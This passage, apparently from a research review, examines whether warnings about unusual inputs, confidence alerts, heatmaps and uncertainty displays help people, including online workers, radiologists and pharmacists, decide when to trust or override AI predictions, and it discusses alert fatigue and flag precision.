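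The researchers chose these cut-offs to make the model's accuracy drop as much as possible. Accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points for defendants and 7 for biographies. For each dataset, 1,296 online workers judged ten ordinary and ten out-of-distribution cases each. Three of the six groups saw the model's prediction and an explanation with every case. The other three saw no predictions while judging, although two of them had seen some during a training phase.

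The next table shows how many of the three groups that saw predictions agreed with the model significantly less, or significantly more, on out-of-distribution cases than on ordinary ones.

| Dataset | All predictions | Right predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial | less in 3 groups | less in 3 groups | less in 3 groups |
| COMPAS | less in 1 group | no clear difference | less in 1 group |
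| Biographies | more in 1 group | more in 2 groups | no clear difference |

Liu and colleagues suggest that participants recognised that the model was more likely to be wrong about young defendants. In the pretrial data, participants accepted fewer of the model's wrong predictions but also fewer of its correct ones, so at least part of the change was a general drop in agreement.

A further reason for doubt is that, in both defendant datasets, all three groups that saw no predictions also agreed with the model less on young defendants. They could not have been reacting to its predictions. A simpler explanation is that their own judgements of young defendants differed from those of a model trained without any.

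Seeing the predictions may have made the model's mistakes harder to spot. In both datasets, people who judged young defendants without help matched the model's right predictions significantly more often than its wrong ones. In each dataset, only one of the three groups that saw predictions did so. The differences in the other groups may have been too small to detect, but there is little sign that people used the predictions selectively.

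Participants did no better on ordinary defendants, where they tended to agree with the model slightly more often when it was wrong than when it was right. On biographies, they agreed with correct predictions more often than with wrong ones, by nearly 20 percentage points for ordinary biographies and by as much as 30–40 points for short ones in some groups.

### Why short biographies were different

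In interviews with 15 pilot participants, people said they were more confident about biographies than about defendants. They felt that a biography usually contained enough information to identify someone's profession, but that a defendant's profile left out much that mattered. Liu and colleagues suggest that participants turned to the AI when a biography was too short to make the profession clear. A young defendant's profile has the same seven attributes as an older defendant's, so an unusual age did not leave participants with less information.

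This explanation is plausible, but the difference it would explain is small. Agreement with the model usually differed by less than 2 percentage points between short and long biographies, compared with about 10 points between young and older defendants. Participants without help were also more accurate on short biographies than on long ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that short texts gave them too little to judge by.

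That difference in accuracy may account for part of the result. Agreeing with a correct prediction is the same as answering correctly, so if short biographies are easier for people, they will agree with correct predictions more often even if their reliance stays the same. Agreement with correct predictions did rise in all three groups that saw no predictions.

The accuracies also show how much anyone could have gained by setting the model aside:

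| Dataset | People alone, ordinary cases | Model, ordinary cases | People alone, out-of-distribution | Model, out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| COMPAS | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Biographies | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

Suppose a flag marked every out-of-distribution case and led people to decide those cases without the model. Their accuracy on those cases would be about 1 percentage point higher than the model's in the pretrial data, about 2 points lower in COMPAS and about 8 points lower for biographies. Following the model on short biographies was therefore sensible, even though they were unlike its training data. On the defendant cases, judges might do better than the online workers who took part.

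Some participants could change a defendant's age or criminal record, or delete words from a biography, and watch how the prediction changed. These interactive explanations did not raise accuracy or reduce agreement with wrong predictions, compared with static explanations that highlighted the important features. Participants who judged defendants still found the interactive ones more useful. Changing a defendant's age can show how much age affects the prediction, but not whether the training data included anyone under 25.

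The interactive displays also changed which features participants said most influenced their decisions. In the pretrial data, those who used the displays were more likely to name age and type of offence, and less likely to name prior convictions, one of the three features most closely correlated with the outcome. In COMPAS, they were more likely to name race and sex. Liu and colleagues warn that such displays might reinforce people's existing biases.

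### Knowing that models fail on unfamiliar data

In 2021, Chiang and Yin ran an experiment on covariate shift, in which a model receives a different mix of inputs from the one it was trained on, while the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same. People relied on the model more on out-of-distribution cases, although it performed worse there, according to *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), a study of content moderation. This is the opposite of what happened with young defendants. Either the participants did not notice the shift or they did not see it as a reason to doubt the model, but their reliance alone cannot show which.

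People may rely on a model more when a case is unfamiliar to them as well as to the model. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people with little feedback on a model's performance judge it partly by whether it agrees with them on cases they feel sure about. On an unfamiliar case, they may have no firm opinion to check the model against. If they have come to trust the model on easy cases, they could then keep trusting it on cases where it is less reliable.

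One possible remedy is to teach people how models fail. Chiang and Yin (2022) studied this approach with laypeople in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) proposed a more practical exercise, in which users debug an AI system to develop a critical attitude towards its advice. It argued that a model's accuracy on one dataset is a poor guide to its accuracy on unfamiliar data, so users need another way to judge individual predictions.

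The 2020 image experiment offers some evidence that knowledge helps. Suresh and colleagues tested participants on mathematics and logic, and on machine learning. The 19 who scored highest in both areas resisted wrong recommendations significantly better than three of the other four groups, but even they often followed wrong advice. People who know more about machine learning may differ from others in many ways, so a short lesson might not have the same effect. People also can't easily tell whether they need one, because participants with low machine learning scores were about equally likely to rate themselves at any level from "no knowledge" to "expert".

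A lesson also leaves people to recognise unusual cases themselves. A blurry photograph is easy to spot, but a 24-year-old defendant or a 250-character biography looks ordinary, and only someone who knows the training data can tell that the model was never trained on such cases.

In the earlier example of 1,000 predictions, a user who was right 65% of the time raised the number of correct answers from the AI's 800 to 830 by taking over the 200 atypical cases. Suppose the same user knows that one prediction in five is atypical but cannot tell which, and takes over 200 cases at random. The AI would have got about 160 of these right, while the user gets about 130. The total falls to about 770, below the 800 the user would get by always following the AI.

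*Warnings and Endorsements* (DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues, first released as a working paper in 2024) provides direct evidence that people have trouble telling unusual cases from ordinary ones. Participants in an online experiment adjusted an AI algorithm's numerical predictions. Some cases resembled the algorithm's training data, and others were outliers that called for larger adjustments. Participants who saw a mixture made adjustments that were too similar for both kinds. Their final predictions were 143–176% further from the best possible ones than those of participants who saw only ordinary cases or only outliers. The main difficulty was therefore knowing when to make a larger adjustment, rather than making it.

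In a second experiment, the researchers added messages about individual cases. A warning that a case had outlying values reduced the average distance from the best prediction by 35%. A message that a case was like the training data reduced it by 28%, and the two together reduced it by 49%. In a third experiment, the messages also worked when values were only slightly outside the range of the training data, where people would have the most trouble noticing anything unusual. Messages about individual cases can therefore help where general knowledge is not enough, although about half of the original error remained even with both.

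## A warning about unusual apartments

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues set out to learn whether people use a model better when they can see how it works. Between 2018 and 2021 they reported four experiments in which a total of 3,800 online workers in the United States priced apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear regression. They tried a red warning about unusual apartments only after finding that people who could see how the model worked were worse at correcting some of its mistakes.

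### How showing the workings backfired

The simpler of two models used a short formula:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Half of the participants who got this model saw the numbers in the formula, known as coefficients. The other half saw only the resulting price, so for them the model was a black box. The second model added six features, including the number of bedrooms, and again half of its users saw the coefficients. All participants saw all eight features of each apartment.

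In the first experiment, 998 participants had a model to help them and 252 worked alone. They practised on ten apartments, learning the sale price of each, and then priced twelve more without feedback. For each of these, participants with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate.

The last two apartments each had one bedroom, but one had two bathrooms and the other had three. Both models overpriced them because of the extra bathrooms. The two-bathroom apartment was real, but the researchers invented the three-bathroom one, so it had no true price.

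On the ten ordinary apartments, people with a model were more accurate than people working alone, and would have done better still by copying the model's price. The order was reversed on the two-bathroom apartment, which had sold for $649,000. The simpler model put it at $1.19 million, and people working alone came closest to the sale price. A flag can help when, as here, the model is more accurate than people on ordinary cases but less accurate on an unusual one.

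Participants who saw the coefficients did worse on the three-bathroom apartment, with estimates closer to the model's excessive price than those of participants with a black box (p = 0.003). The results for the two-bathroom apartment are harder to interpret. Participants who saw the coefficients were clearly further from the sale price but not significantly closer to the model's price. These results ought to agree, because an estimate between the two prices can only move away from one by moving towards the other.

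For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 750 new participants and divided the prices by ten, which brought them close to typical American prices. Again, people who saw the coefficients stayed closer to the model's price for the three-bathroom apartment (p < 0.001), so unfamiliarity with New York prices is unlikely to explain the result.

The third experiment, with 1,000 participants, did not show the same effect. Participants priced all twelve apartments before they knew a model was involved. They then saw the model's price next to their own first estimate and could revise it, which let the researchers calculate weight of advice. People who saw the coefficients corrected the model about as much as the others, both for two bathrooms (p = 0.34) and for three (p = 0.85). Describing the black box as a "human expert" did not significantly change how closely people followed it.

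### Testing the warning

The fourth experiment had 800 new participants and used only the two-feature model. The researchers independently varied whether participants saw the coefficients and whether they saw a warning on unusual apartments. Each of the four combinations had about 200 participants.

After five practice apartments and five ordinary test apartments, participants priced three more. The first and last of these, shown in random order, each had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the middle one was ordinary. Participants saw the model's predicted price, rated their confidence in it and gave their own estimate. They no longer had to guess the model's prediction.

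| Apartment | Model's price | Sale price | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bedroom, three bathrooms, 726 sq ft | $1,516,000 | none (invented) | for half of participants |
| One bedroom, one bathroom, 788 sq ft | $878,000 | $1,170,000 | never |
| One bedroom, three bathrooms, 350 sq ft | $1,140,000 | none (invented) | for half of participants |

Participants saw the model's prices rounded to the nearest $100,000. Those assigned to the warning also saw red text above the apartment's details that read, "Attention: This apartment has an unusual combination of # Bedrooms and # Bathrooms." A second message below the details read, "Please take the unusual configuration of this apartment into consideration when making predictions."

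The warning moved estimates further from the model's excessive price for both apartments. The t statistic, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard error of that difference, was −4.72 for the larger apartment and −5.00 for the smaller one (p < 0.001 for each). The researchers had decided in advance to measure each estimate minus the model's price, so the negative values mean that warned participants gave lower prices than unwarned participants.

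The size of the effect follows from the t statistic and the numbers of participants in the two groups, n₁ and n₂:

difference in standard deviations = t × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

The warning lowered estimates by about 0.33 standard deviations for the larger apartment and 0.35 for the smaller one, based on 403 participants who saw it and 397 who did not. If estimates followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen participant with the warning would have given a lower price than one without it about 60% of the time.

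Without the warning, participants again stayed closer to the model's price if they saw the coefficients (p < 0.001 for both apartments). With the warning, the difference was not significant (p = 0.996 for the larger apartment and p = 0.10 for the smaller).

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much the warning helped each group. The figures below are in standard deviations and assume that estimates varied equally in all four groups.

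| | 726 sq ft | 350 sq ft |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between shown and hidden coefficients, no warning | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Gap between shown and hidden coefficients, with warning | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Effect of the warning when coefficients were shown | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Effect of the warning when coefficients were hidden | 0.15 | 0.26 |

The warning mostly helped people who saw the model's coefficients. For people with a black box, the effect on the larger apartment is small enough that it could be due to chance. Many AI systems don't show users coefficients, so the last row is the better guide to how much a similar warning would help people who use those systems.

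It is also less certain that the warning reduced the harm from showing the coefficients. A gap can be significant in one group and not in another even if the gaps are about the same size. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues report no direct test of the reduction. Under the same assumption of equal variation, such a test would give a p-value of about 0.01 for the larger apartment and about 0.2 for the smaller one.

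### Why the coefficients may have done harm

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two causes. One is information overload, since people looking at a lot of numbers may not notice an apartment's odd layout. The other is anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have already seen.

In the first two experiments, participants gave their estimates with their own guess of the model's prediction still on the screen. People who saw the simpler model's coefficients could work out that it would price the three-bathroom apartment at about $1.5 million, so they had a high number in front of them. People with a black-box model seem to have assumed that it would adjust for the odd layout. They guessed lower, and seeing that guess may have lowered their final estimates.

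The third experiment replaced these guesses with participants' own first estimates, made before they saw any model. The anchors therefore no longer depended on whether people saw the coefficients, and the difference between the groups disappeared. But those participants had looked at every apartment once without coefficients to distract them, so overload could explain the result equally well.

In the fourth experiment, participants made no guess or first estimate that could serve as an anchor. Without the warning, those who saw the coefficients still did worse. Anchoring cannot explain this result, although it may have added to the effect in the first two experiments.

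Overload also fits the finding that the warning helped most when the coefficients were visible. The results for ordinary apartments in the first two experiments support it too. Among the groups that had a model, people who saw all eight coefficients were the worst at guessing its predictions and gave the least accurate estimates.

However, if too much information hid the odd layouts, eight coefficients should have hidden them more than two did. The researchers saw no strong effect of the number of features on how well people corrected the model's mistakes, so they used only the simpler model in the fourth experiment. Anchoring could have masked such an effect in the earlier experiments, because people who saw eight coefficients were less able to work out the model's high price in advance.

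Alternatively, the coefficients may have made the high price seem reasonable. Someone who learns that each bathroom adds $350,000 has an explanation for the high price of a three-bathroom apartment. A warning about the bathrooms could weaken that explanation, or it could draw attention to a detail the person had missed. The researchers did not report whether participants had noticed the odd layout, so we can't tell from their results which account is right.

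The model's price may also have acted as an anchor. In the first experiment, every group with a model priced the unusual apartments higher than the group without one. But giving weight to the model was reasonable, since it was more accurate than its users on ordinary apartments. Collins makes a similar point in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* about an experiment that led participants to expect 85% accuracy from an AI that was 58% accurate. Collins is reluctant to call people biased for acting on misleading information. The apartment study did not misstate the model's accuracy, but participants could not have learned from the practice apartments how badly the model would price ones with extra bathrooms.

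### No false alarms

The warning appeared only on apartments that the model had priced far too high, so there were no false alarms. A participant who lowered every flagged price without thinking would have done as well as one who considered each apartment carefully. The result shows that a warning can reduce over-reliance, but not that it helps people tell right predictions from wrong ones.

A system that flagged every apartment with more bathrooms than bedrooms might raise false alarms about studios. It would flag both of the study's three-bathroom apartments, but also every studio, since a studio has one bathroom and no separate bedroom. One of the ordinary test apartments in the fourth experiment was a studio that sold for $775,000, while the model predicted $630,000. Anyone who responded to a flag by estimating below the model's price would have moved further from the true price.

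The warning did not say whether the model's price was too high or too low, but on average participants adjusted it in the right direction. This suggests that they used what they knew about homes, though some of them may already have thought the price was too high and taken the warning as a reason to adjust it more.

It is hard to know which part of the message worked, because it combined red text that drew attention to the apartment, a description of the two features that made it odd, and a request to take them into account. The researchers assigned the message at random, which isolated the effect of the whole message but not of its parts. Participants may have adjusted their estimates partly because the experimenters seemed to want them to. A comparison with red text containing only a request to think carefully would have shown how much the information about the layout mattered.

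The outcome measure has a related weakness. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say that the warning improved participants' predictions, but they measured how far those predictions were from the model's price. Judging by the real two-bathroom apartment, the model's prices for three bathrooms were very likely too high, but we don't know by how much, so the experiment could not detect participants whose predictions were too low. Prices of fairly similar apartments varied widely. The ordinary 788-square-foot one-bedroom sold for $521,000 more than the two-bathroom one, which was only 38 square feet smaller.

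That ordinary apartment could also have shown whether the warning made people distrust the model in general. Half of the model's unusual cases came before it, so everyone assigned to the warning had already seen one. The model's price for it was $292,000 too low, and lowering the estimate further would have been a mistake. But the researchers report tests of the warning only for the two flagged apartments.

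The researchers knew where the model would fail because they could read its coefficients. They suggest that in practice a second model could detect outliers and alert the user. That model would have to find unusual cases without knowing which predictions were wrong, and it would raise some false alarms. Each participant saw only two warnings in a short task, too few to cause alert fatigue, where people start to ignore warnings because they see them so often.

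They also propose hiding a model's coefficients until the user asks for them, and having people make their own prediction before they see the model's. The third experiment is consistent with the second proposal, since showing the coefficients did no detectable harm after people had made their own prediction. But every participant in that experiment predicted first, so we can't tell how much doing so helped.

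### Later tests of similar warnings

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the fourth experiment as of December 2026. The closest later work is the study of outlier warnings by DiSorbo and colleagues, who cite the apartment study. They scored participants by their distance from the best possible prediction, so overcorrecting would have worsened a participant's score. The improvement they found is therefore better evidence that decisions improved than a larger distance from the model's price would be.

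The warnings that DiSorbo and colleagues tested also worked on borderline cases, which are far less obviously unusual than an apartment with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. But the outliers in their task needed larger adjustments, so people could benefit from adjusting more whenever they saw a warning, without judging whether the algorithm was wrong in that case.

Their explanation, that people adjust predictions too similarly for unusual and ordinary cases, does not depend on overload. *The Indispensable Human in the Age of AI*, an article from INFORMS, a professional society for operations research, describes a related habit that Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) call "naïve advice-weighting", in which people tend to blend their own prediction with the AI's unless something prompts them to do otherwise. This habit could explain why people who used a black-box model also overpriced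 the unusual apartments, although they had no coefficients to distract them.

It could also explain the errors on ordinary apartments, where participants made their estimates worse by departing from the model's prediction. The red warning did nothing about these errors, but DiSorbo and colleagues also tested a message that addresses them by telling participants when a case is like the training data.

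## Alerts for anomalous chest x-rays, confidence levels and heatmaps

The warnings about apartments and outliers went to online workers. Doctors usually know far more about their cases than those workers did, and their software already interrupts them often, so a flag has to add something they would not notice themselves. Radensky and colleagues used mock-ups of a pneumonia detector in two studies, published in 2022. Eight physicians gave their opinions on four kinds of alert. The researchers then tested two of these with 33 radiologists and found no significant effect on accuracy.

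### What eight physicians thought of the alerts

Four radiologists and four other physicians each reviewed the same 26 x-rays in a video call while thinking aloud. Sixteen of the x-rays had unusually high or low confidence, a child-like image or a heatmap outside the lungs, and eight of these came with an alert. Participants then rated whether each kind of alert had improved how they used the AI and whether they would want it in future.

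The researchers staged the anomalies. They picked the child-like x-rays by hand from the network's public training dataset, and they presented one correct prediction as wrong because they had too few errors of that kind. The study therefore shows how physicians react to alerts, but not whether software can find the right cases to flag.

Seven of the eight participants wanted the high-confidence alert. Four said it helped them reconsider their answer when they disagreed with the AI. One compared disagreeing with the AI to a disagreement between two human observers, which calls for a third. Two worried that the alert would bias them towards the AI's answer, although another thought some extra false positives were acceptable for pneumonia.

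All four non-radiologists also wanted the low-confidence alert, while the radiologists were divided. Participants mainly used it as a sign that they could disregard the AI. The groups differed more on the input alert, which all four non-radiologists but only one radiologist wanted. Radensky and colleagues suggest that non-radiologists rely more on the AI and so gain more from learning when it is unreliable.

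Four participants said they had disregarded the AI because of an input alert. Others found the alerts irritating or redundant. One complained that the AI was "making an excuse for itself", and another said, "The confidence really says everything that I need to know."

Most participants saw little benefit in the more detailed versions of the alerts, which added material such as typical training images or a bell curve of the model's confidence. Three participants said at least one alert had slowed them down. The researchers asked the last six participants whether they wanted a prediction at all when the AI was less reliable, and two preferred not to have one.

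### Why the heatmap alert was the least popular

The alert about unusual heatmaps was the least popular of the four, though three non-radiologists wanted it. Participants often noticed misplaced heatmaps without help, and commonly disregarded them with or without an alert.

The alert's wording also did not make clear that an unusual explanation was a reason for doubt. One physician found it confusing because it implied "some exceptional case where we actually have some brilliant conclusion". Radensky and colleagues recommend that the alert state that the AI is less reliable. All but one participant also found the four typical heatmaps shown for comparison unhelpful or confusing.

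Another physician trusted the AI more because it had at least detected that its heatmap was probably in the wrong place. This is a sensible reaction to the system as a whole, but if a doctor comes to trust unflagged predictions more, the alert will do harm whenever it misses an error.

Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, also found that showing an AI's weaknesses can raise trust. Nine physicians reviewed outlines of diseased areas that a neural network had drawn on MRI scans. When a colour overlay showed where the network was uncertain, average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and reviews took less time. The researchers had deliberately included good, medium and poor outlines, so higher average trust does not mean that physicians trusted the right ones.

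A heatmap alert can help only if unusual heatmaps go with wrong predictions. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested this without any human readers. They trained a DenseNet-121, the same type of network as in the mock-ups, on x-rays from one American hospital. They then tested it there, at Stanford Hospital and at two hospitals in Hanoi. They also tested a vision transformer, a newer type of image model. For each prediction, they measured how strongly the heatmap was concentrated on the chest:

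enrichment = share of the heatmap's weight inside the chest region ÷ share of the image that the region covers

If the chest region covers half of the image and contains 80% of the heatmap's weight, enrichment is 1.6. A heatmap spread evenly over the image scores 1.

The next table shows how well two scores separated DenseNet-121's correct positive findings from its false ones. The confidence score is the distance between the network's output and its cut-off for reporting a finding. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing.

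| Score | Training hospital | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap enrichment | 48.4% | 48.7% | 61.8% |
| Confidence | 64.6% | 60.7% | 68.5% |

Confidence was a mediocre guide to errors, and the position of the heatmap was a worse one. Heatmap position was informative only in Hanoi, and much of that information came from differences between types of finding rather than between right and wrong predictions of the same type. Adding enrichment to an error detector based on confidence never raised its AUC by more than about one percentage point, for either model at any site, and in Hanoi it made the detector for DenseNet-121 worse. Heatmaps more concentrated on the chest went with slightly more errors at the training hospital but with fewer in Hanoi.

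Fewer than 3% of DenseNet-121's positive findings had an enrichment below 1, although about half or more of its positive findings were wrong. An alert limited to heatmaps with an enrichment below 1 would be rare, but it would miss nearly all of the errors.

Leaving out a misleading heatmap may be better than flagging it. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of people reading x-rays, accuracy generally fell when participants saw a heatmap and rose again when they saw the AI's diagnosis and confidence.

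### Testing the confidence alerts with 33 radiologists

Radensky and colleagues included only the two confidence alerts in their second study. The radiologists in the first study had liked those best, and the input and heatmap alerts needed a lot of redesign. The researchers never tested whether these other two alerts affect accuracy.

Thirty-three radiologists completed an online survey with three practice x-rays, nine x-rays with alerts on and nine with alerts off. The two sets of nine appeared in random order. For each x-ray, the radiologists first rated on a seven-point scale whether the patient had a lung opacity suspicious for pneumonia. They then saw the AI's prediction and confidence, plus a heatmap if the prediction was "pneumonia", and rated the x-ray again.

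Each set had five x-rays with ordinary confidence (69–87%), two with low confidence (51% and 56%) and two with high confidence (96% and 99%). In both the low and high pairs, one prediction was right and the other was wrong. Because both sets showed the confidence as a number, the experiment isolated the effect of drawing attention to an unusual value.

The researchers compared how much closer each radiologist moved to the correct answer with an alert and without one. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and adds up the ranks of those in one direction to get V. The p-values below include a correction for running four tests.

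| Alert | AI's prediction | V | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | right | 6 | 0.69 |
| High confidence | wrong | 3 | 0.93 |
| Low confidence | right | 10.5 | 1.0 |
| Low confidence | wrong | 7.5 | 1.0 |

None of the differences was close to significant. Radiologists did not clearly prefer the version with alerts either. Their median agreement that they would use it was 4 out of 7, compared with 3 for the version without alerts (p = 0.44).

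Radensky and colleagues offer three possible reasons. One is that the flagged confidence levels were extreme in absolute terms, so radiologists could see without an alert that 99% was high and 51% was low. An alert might add more for a model whose confidence rarely exceeds 75%, because 78% would be unusually high for that model but wouldn't look high.

The x-rays were also easy, because the researchers wanted reliable labels and kept only images on which five expert radiologists agreed. On average, participants' first answers were correct for seven of the eight x-rays with unusual confidence levels, which left little room for improvement. Finally, the alerts were shorter and perhaps less noticeable than in the first study.

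The low but non-significant V values in the table imply that the test counted at most eight of the 33 radiologists in any comparison. It ignores those who moved equally far with and without the alert. If it had counted 20, the ranks would add up to 210, V would be around 105 if alerts had no effect, and values as low as those in the table would be significant. Each comparison also used only one pair of x-rays per radiologist. The study is therefore weak evidence that confidence alerts have no effect, especially on harder images.

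The mix of cases made it hard for the alerts to help. All five predictions with ordinary confidence were right, while half of those with very high confidence were wrong. A radiologist who took the green box as a reason to follow the AI would have been misled as often as helped. The even split let the researchers analyze right and wrong predictions separately, but a high-confidence alert would be more useful in practice if the model's confidence reflected its accuracy.

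### Wanting an alert and benefiting from it

Participants in the first study mostly welcomed confidence alerts, but the second study found no clear preference for them. Unlike the first, the second study asked about high- and low-confidence alerts together, and radiologists may want only the high-confidence ones. Opinions about an alert are also a poor guide to its effect on decisions. A doctor can value a warning that confirms a doubt they already had, even if it doesn't change their diagnosis.

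Physicians still ask for this kind of information. In a 2026 interview study, *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, a radiologist complained, "The software will never say that it doesn't know." Radiologists in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026) wanted cues they could act on that wouldn't clutter the screen or disrupt their own reading of the image.

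Few studies can link what clinicians want from AI to how well they perform with it. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a 2025 review, found only five studies that measured clinicians' attitudes, decisions and performance together.

### Recent tests with clinicians

No reader study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested how telling physicians that an image is out-of-distribution affects their diagnoses. Recent work has focused on detecting such images. The detector in *Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Shifts in Chest X-ray Imaging* (2025) was 97.5% accurate at identifying chest x-rays taken from the side. The system in *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness* (2026) is meant to catch inputs such as x-rays of limbs uploaded by mistake.

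A doctor would recognise either kind of image without a flag. A warning could be more useful for an ordinary-looking x-ray taken on a scanner that was missing from the training data. The system could also show a graded score of how familiar an input is to the model, which researchers have tried with lay users.

The closest recent trial was about uncertainty rather than unusual inputs. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025), 30 pharmacists checked whether photographs of filled prescriptions showed the right pills. Between January and May 2023, each pharmacist checked 100 prescriptions alone and 100 with advice from a ResNet-34 image classifier. For half of the pharmacists, the advice included a histogram of 50 predictions by slightly different versions of the network, which showed how uncertain the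 network was.

| AI's advice | Cases per 100 | Correct decisions, no AI | Correct decisions, advice only | Correct decisions, advice with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rightly accept | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Wrongly reject | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| Rightly reject | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrongly accept | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |

The histogram seems to have reduced over-reliance on wrong advice, but it also led pharmacists to reject more correctly filled prescriptions that the AI had advised accepting. Such prescriptions were the most common cases, so overall accuracy was slightly lower with the histogram (93.1%) than without it (94.2%). A pharmacist might still accept this trade-off, because a needless second check does less harm than giving a patient the wrong drug.

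There is little evidence on that most dangerous error. Each group had 15 pharmacists who each saw two such cases, so 83.3% and 76.7% are 25 and 23 correct decisions out of 30. Lester and colleagues also lowered the AI's accuracy from 98.5% to 79% so that pharmacists would see enough errors. In a real pharmacy, almost all the advice would be right, and unnecessary doubts about it would matter more.

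Experts often accept wrong predictions even when they see uncertainty scores. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) showed five medical experts an AI's classifications of blood cells along with such scores. The experts agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Some of the wrong predictions had low uncertainty scores, which gave the experts no reason to doubt them.

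A simple flag might be easier to use than a number. *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* (2026) found that AI agents made better use of a yes-or-no warning about likely errors than of raw uncertainty figures. Nobody has yet shown this for clinicians using that system.

### When alerts accumulate

Both of Radensky and colleagues' studies were too short to show what happens when doctors see alerts every day. The researchers acknowledge that anomalies were probably much more frequent in the first study than they would be in practice. In the second, four of the nine x-rays in the alert set had an anomaly. Their wider definition of unusual confidence covered the highest and lowest 20% of values, so a system that flagged both would show an alert on about 40% of x-rays similar to its training data.

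Research on older clinical software suggests that this would be far too many alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed the records of 112 primary care clinicians at outpatient clinics in and around New York from 2010 to 2013. They received nearly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and more than 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. Like alerts for anomalous x-rays, these were meant to make busy clinicians stop and reconsider, though they did not come from image classifiers.

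The median clinician accepted about 19% of reminders and less than 1% of drug alerts. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. If this held for an individual clinician who accepted 20% of reminders with three per visit, that clinician would accept 14% with four and about 10% with five.

About a quarter of reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already received for the same patient that year. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats. Clinicians overrode 88% of repeats when they had overridden the original reminder, compared with 52% when they had accepted it.

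Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians without changing the number of alerts they received, so other differences between the clinicians could explain part of the pattern. Overriding an alert can also be the right decision. Still, the results suggest that the problem is the number of uninformative alerts, rather than clinicians growing used to an alert over time. Of six new reminders they followed for at least six months, only one showed an early peak and then a decline, and it was for flu vaccinations, which are seasonal. A rare and informative flag might therefore keep its effect.

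Hospital studies have had similar results. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, covered 48 studies of alerts from patient monitors. The effects were mainly negative in 30 and positive in 14. Frequent alerts with many false alarms made staff less responsive, and some staff switched alarms off.

*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a 2025 review, describes a medical centre whose system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. After the centre cut the number by 75%, to 12, clinicians accepted the system more readily. About four of the original 48 were clinically significant, so if the centre kept all four, their share of the alerts rose from one in twelve to one in three.

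Removing alerts doesn't always change what doctors do. In *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (2025), 76% of physicians found alerts helpful, but 81% felt overwhelmed by their number and 55% admitted dismissing some without reading them. When the researchers removed about 13,000 non-critical alerts a month, prescribing did not change significantly.

### How precise a flag has to be

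The share of flags that point to a real error depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose a system flags 80% of an AI's wrong predictions and 10% of its right ones. For 1,000 predictions, the results would be:

| AI's error rate | Wrong predictions flagged | Right predictions flagged | Share of flags that mark an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% |

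The flag detects errors equally well in all three rows, but with the most accurate AI, 13 of every 14 flags would be false alarms. At a 1% error rate, at least half of the flags would mark real errors only if the system flagged no more than about 0.8% of the correct predictions. A flag that worked well in an experiment with many AI errors may therefore be a nuisance in a hospital where the AI is usually right.

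Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, calculated this trade-off for a commercial AI that detects bleeding in head CT scans. Five additional neural networks analyzed each scan, and the system flagged the AI's prediction if too few of them agreed with it. The researchers compared the rate of false alarms with the relative gain in accuracy possible if radiologists corrected the flagged errors.

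| Share of patients with bleeding | AI's prediction | Relative gain in accuracy | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | bleeding | 4.7% | 0.89% |
| 30% | no bleeding | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 5% | bleeding | 38% | 0.14% |
| 5% | no bleeding | 0.41% | 1.4% |

When only 5% of patients have a bleed, the AI's "no bleeding" predictions are right 98% of the time, so flagging them produces too many false alarms to be worthwhile. Flagging "bleeding" predictions is much more useful in this case, because more of them are wrong. A hospital could therefore flag only one of the two types of prediction, or use different cut-offs in its emergency department and its outpatient clinics.

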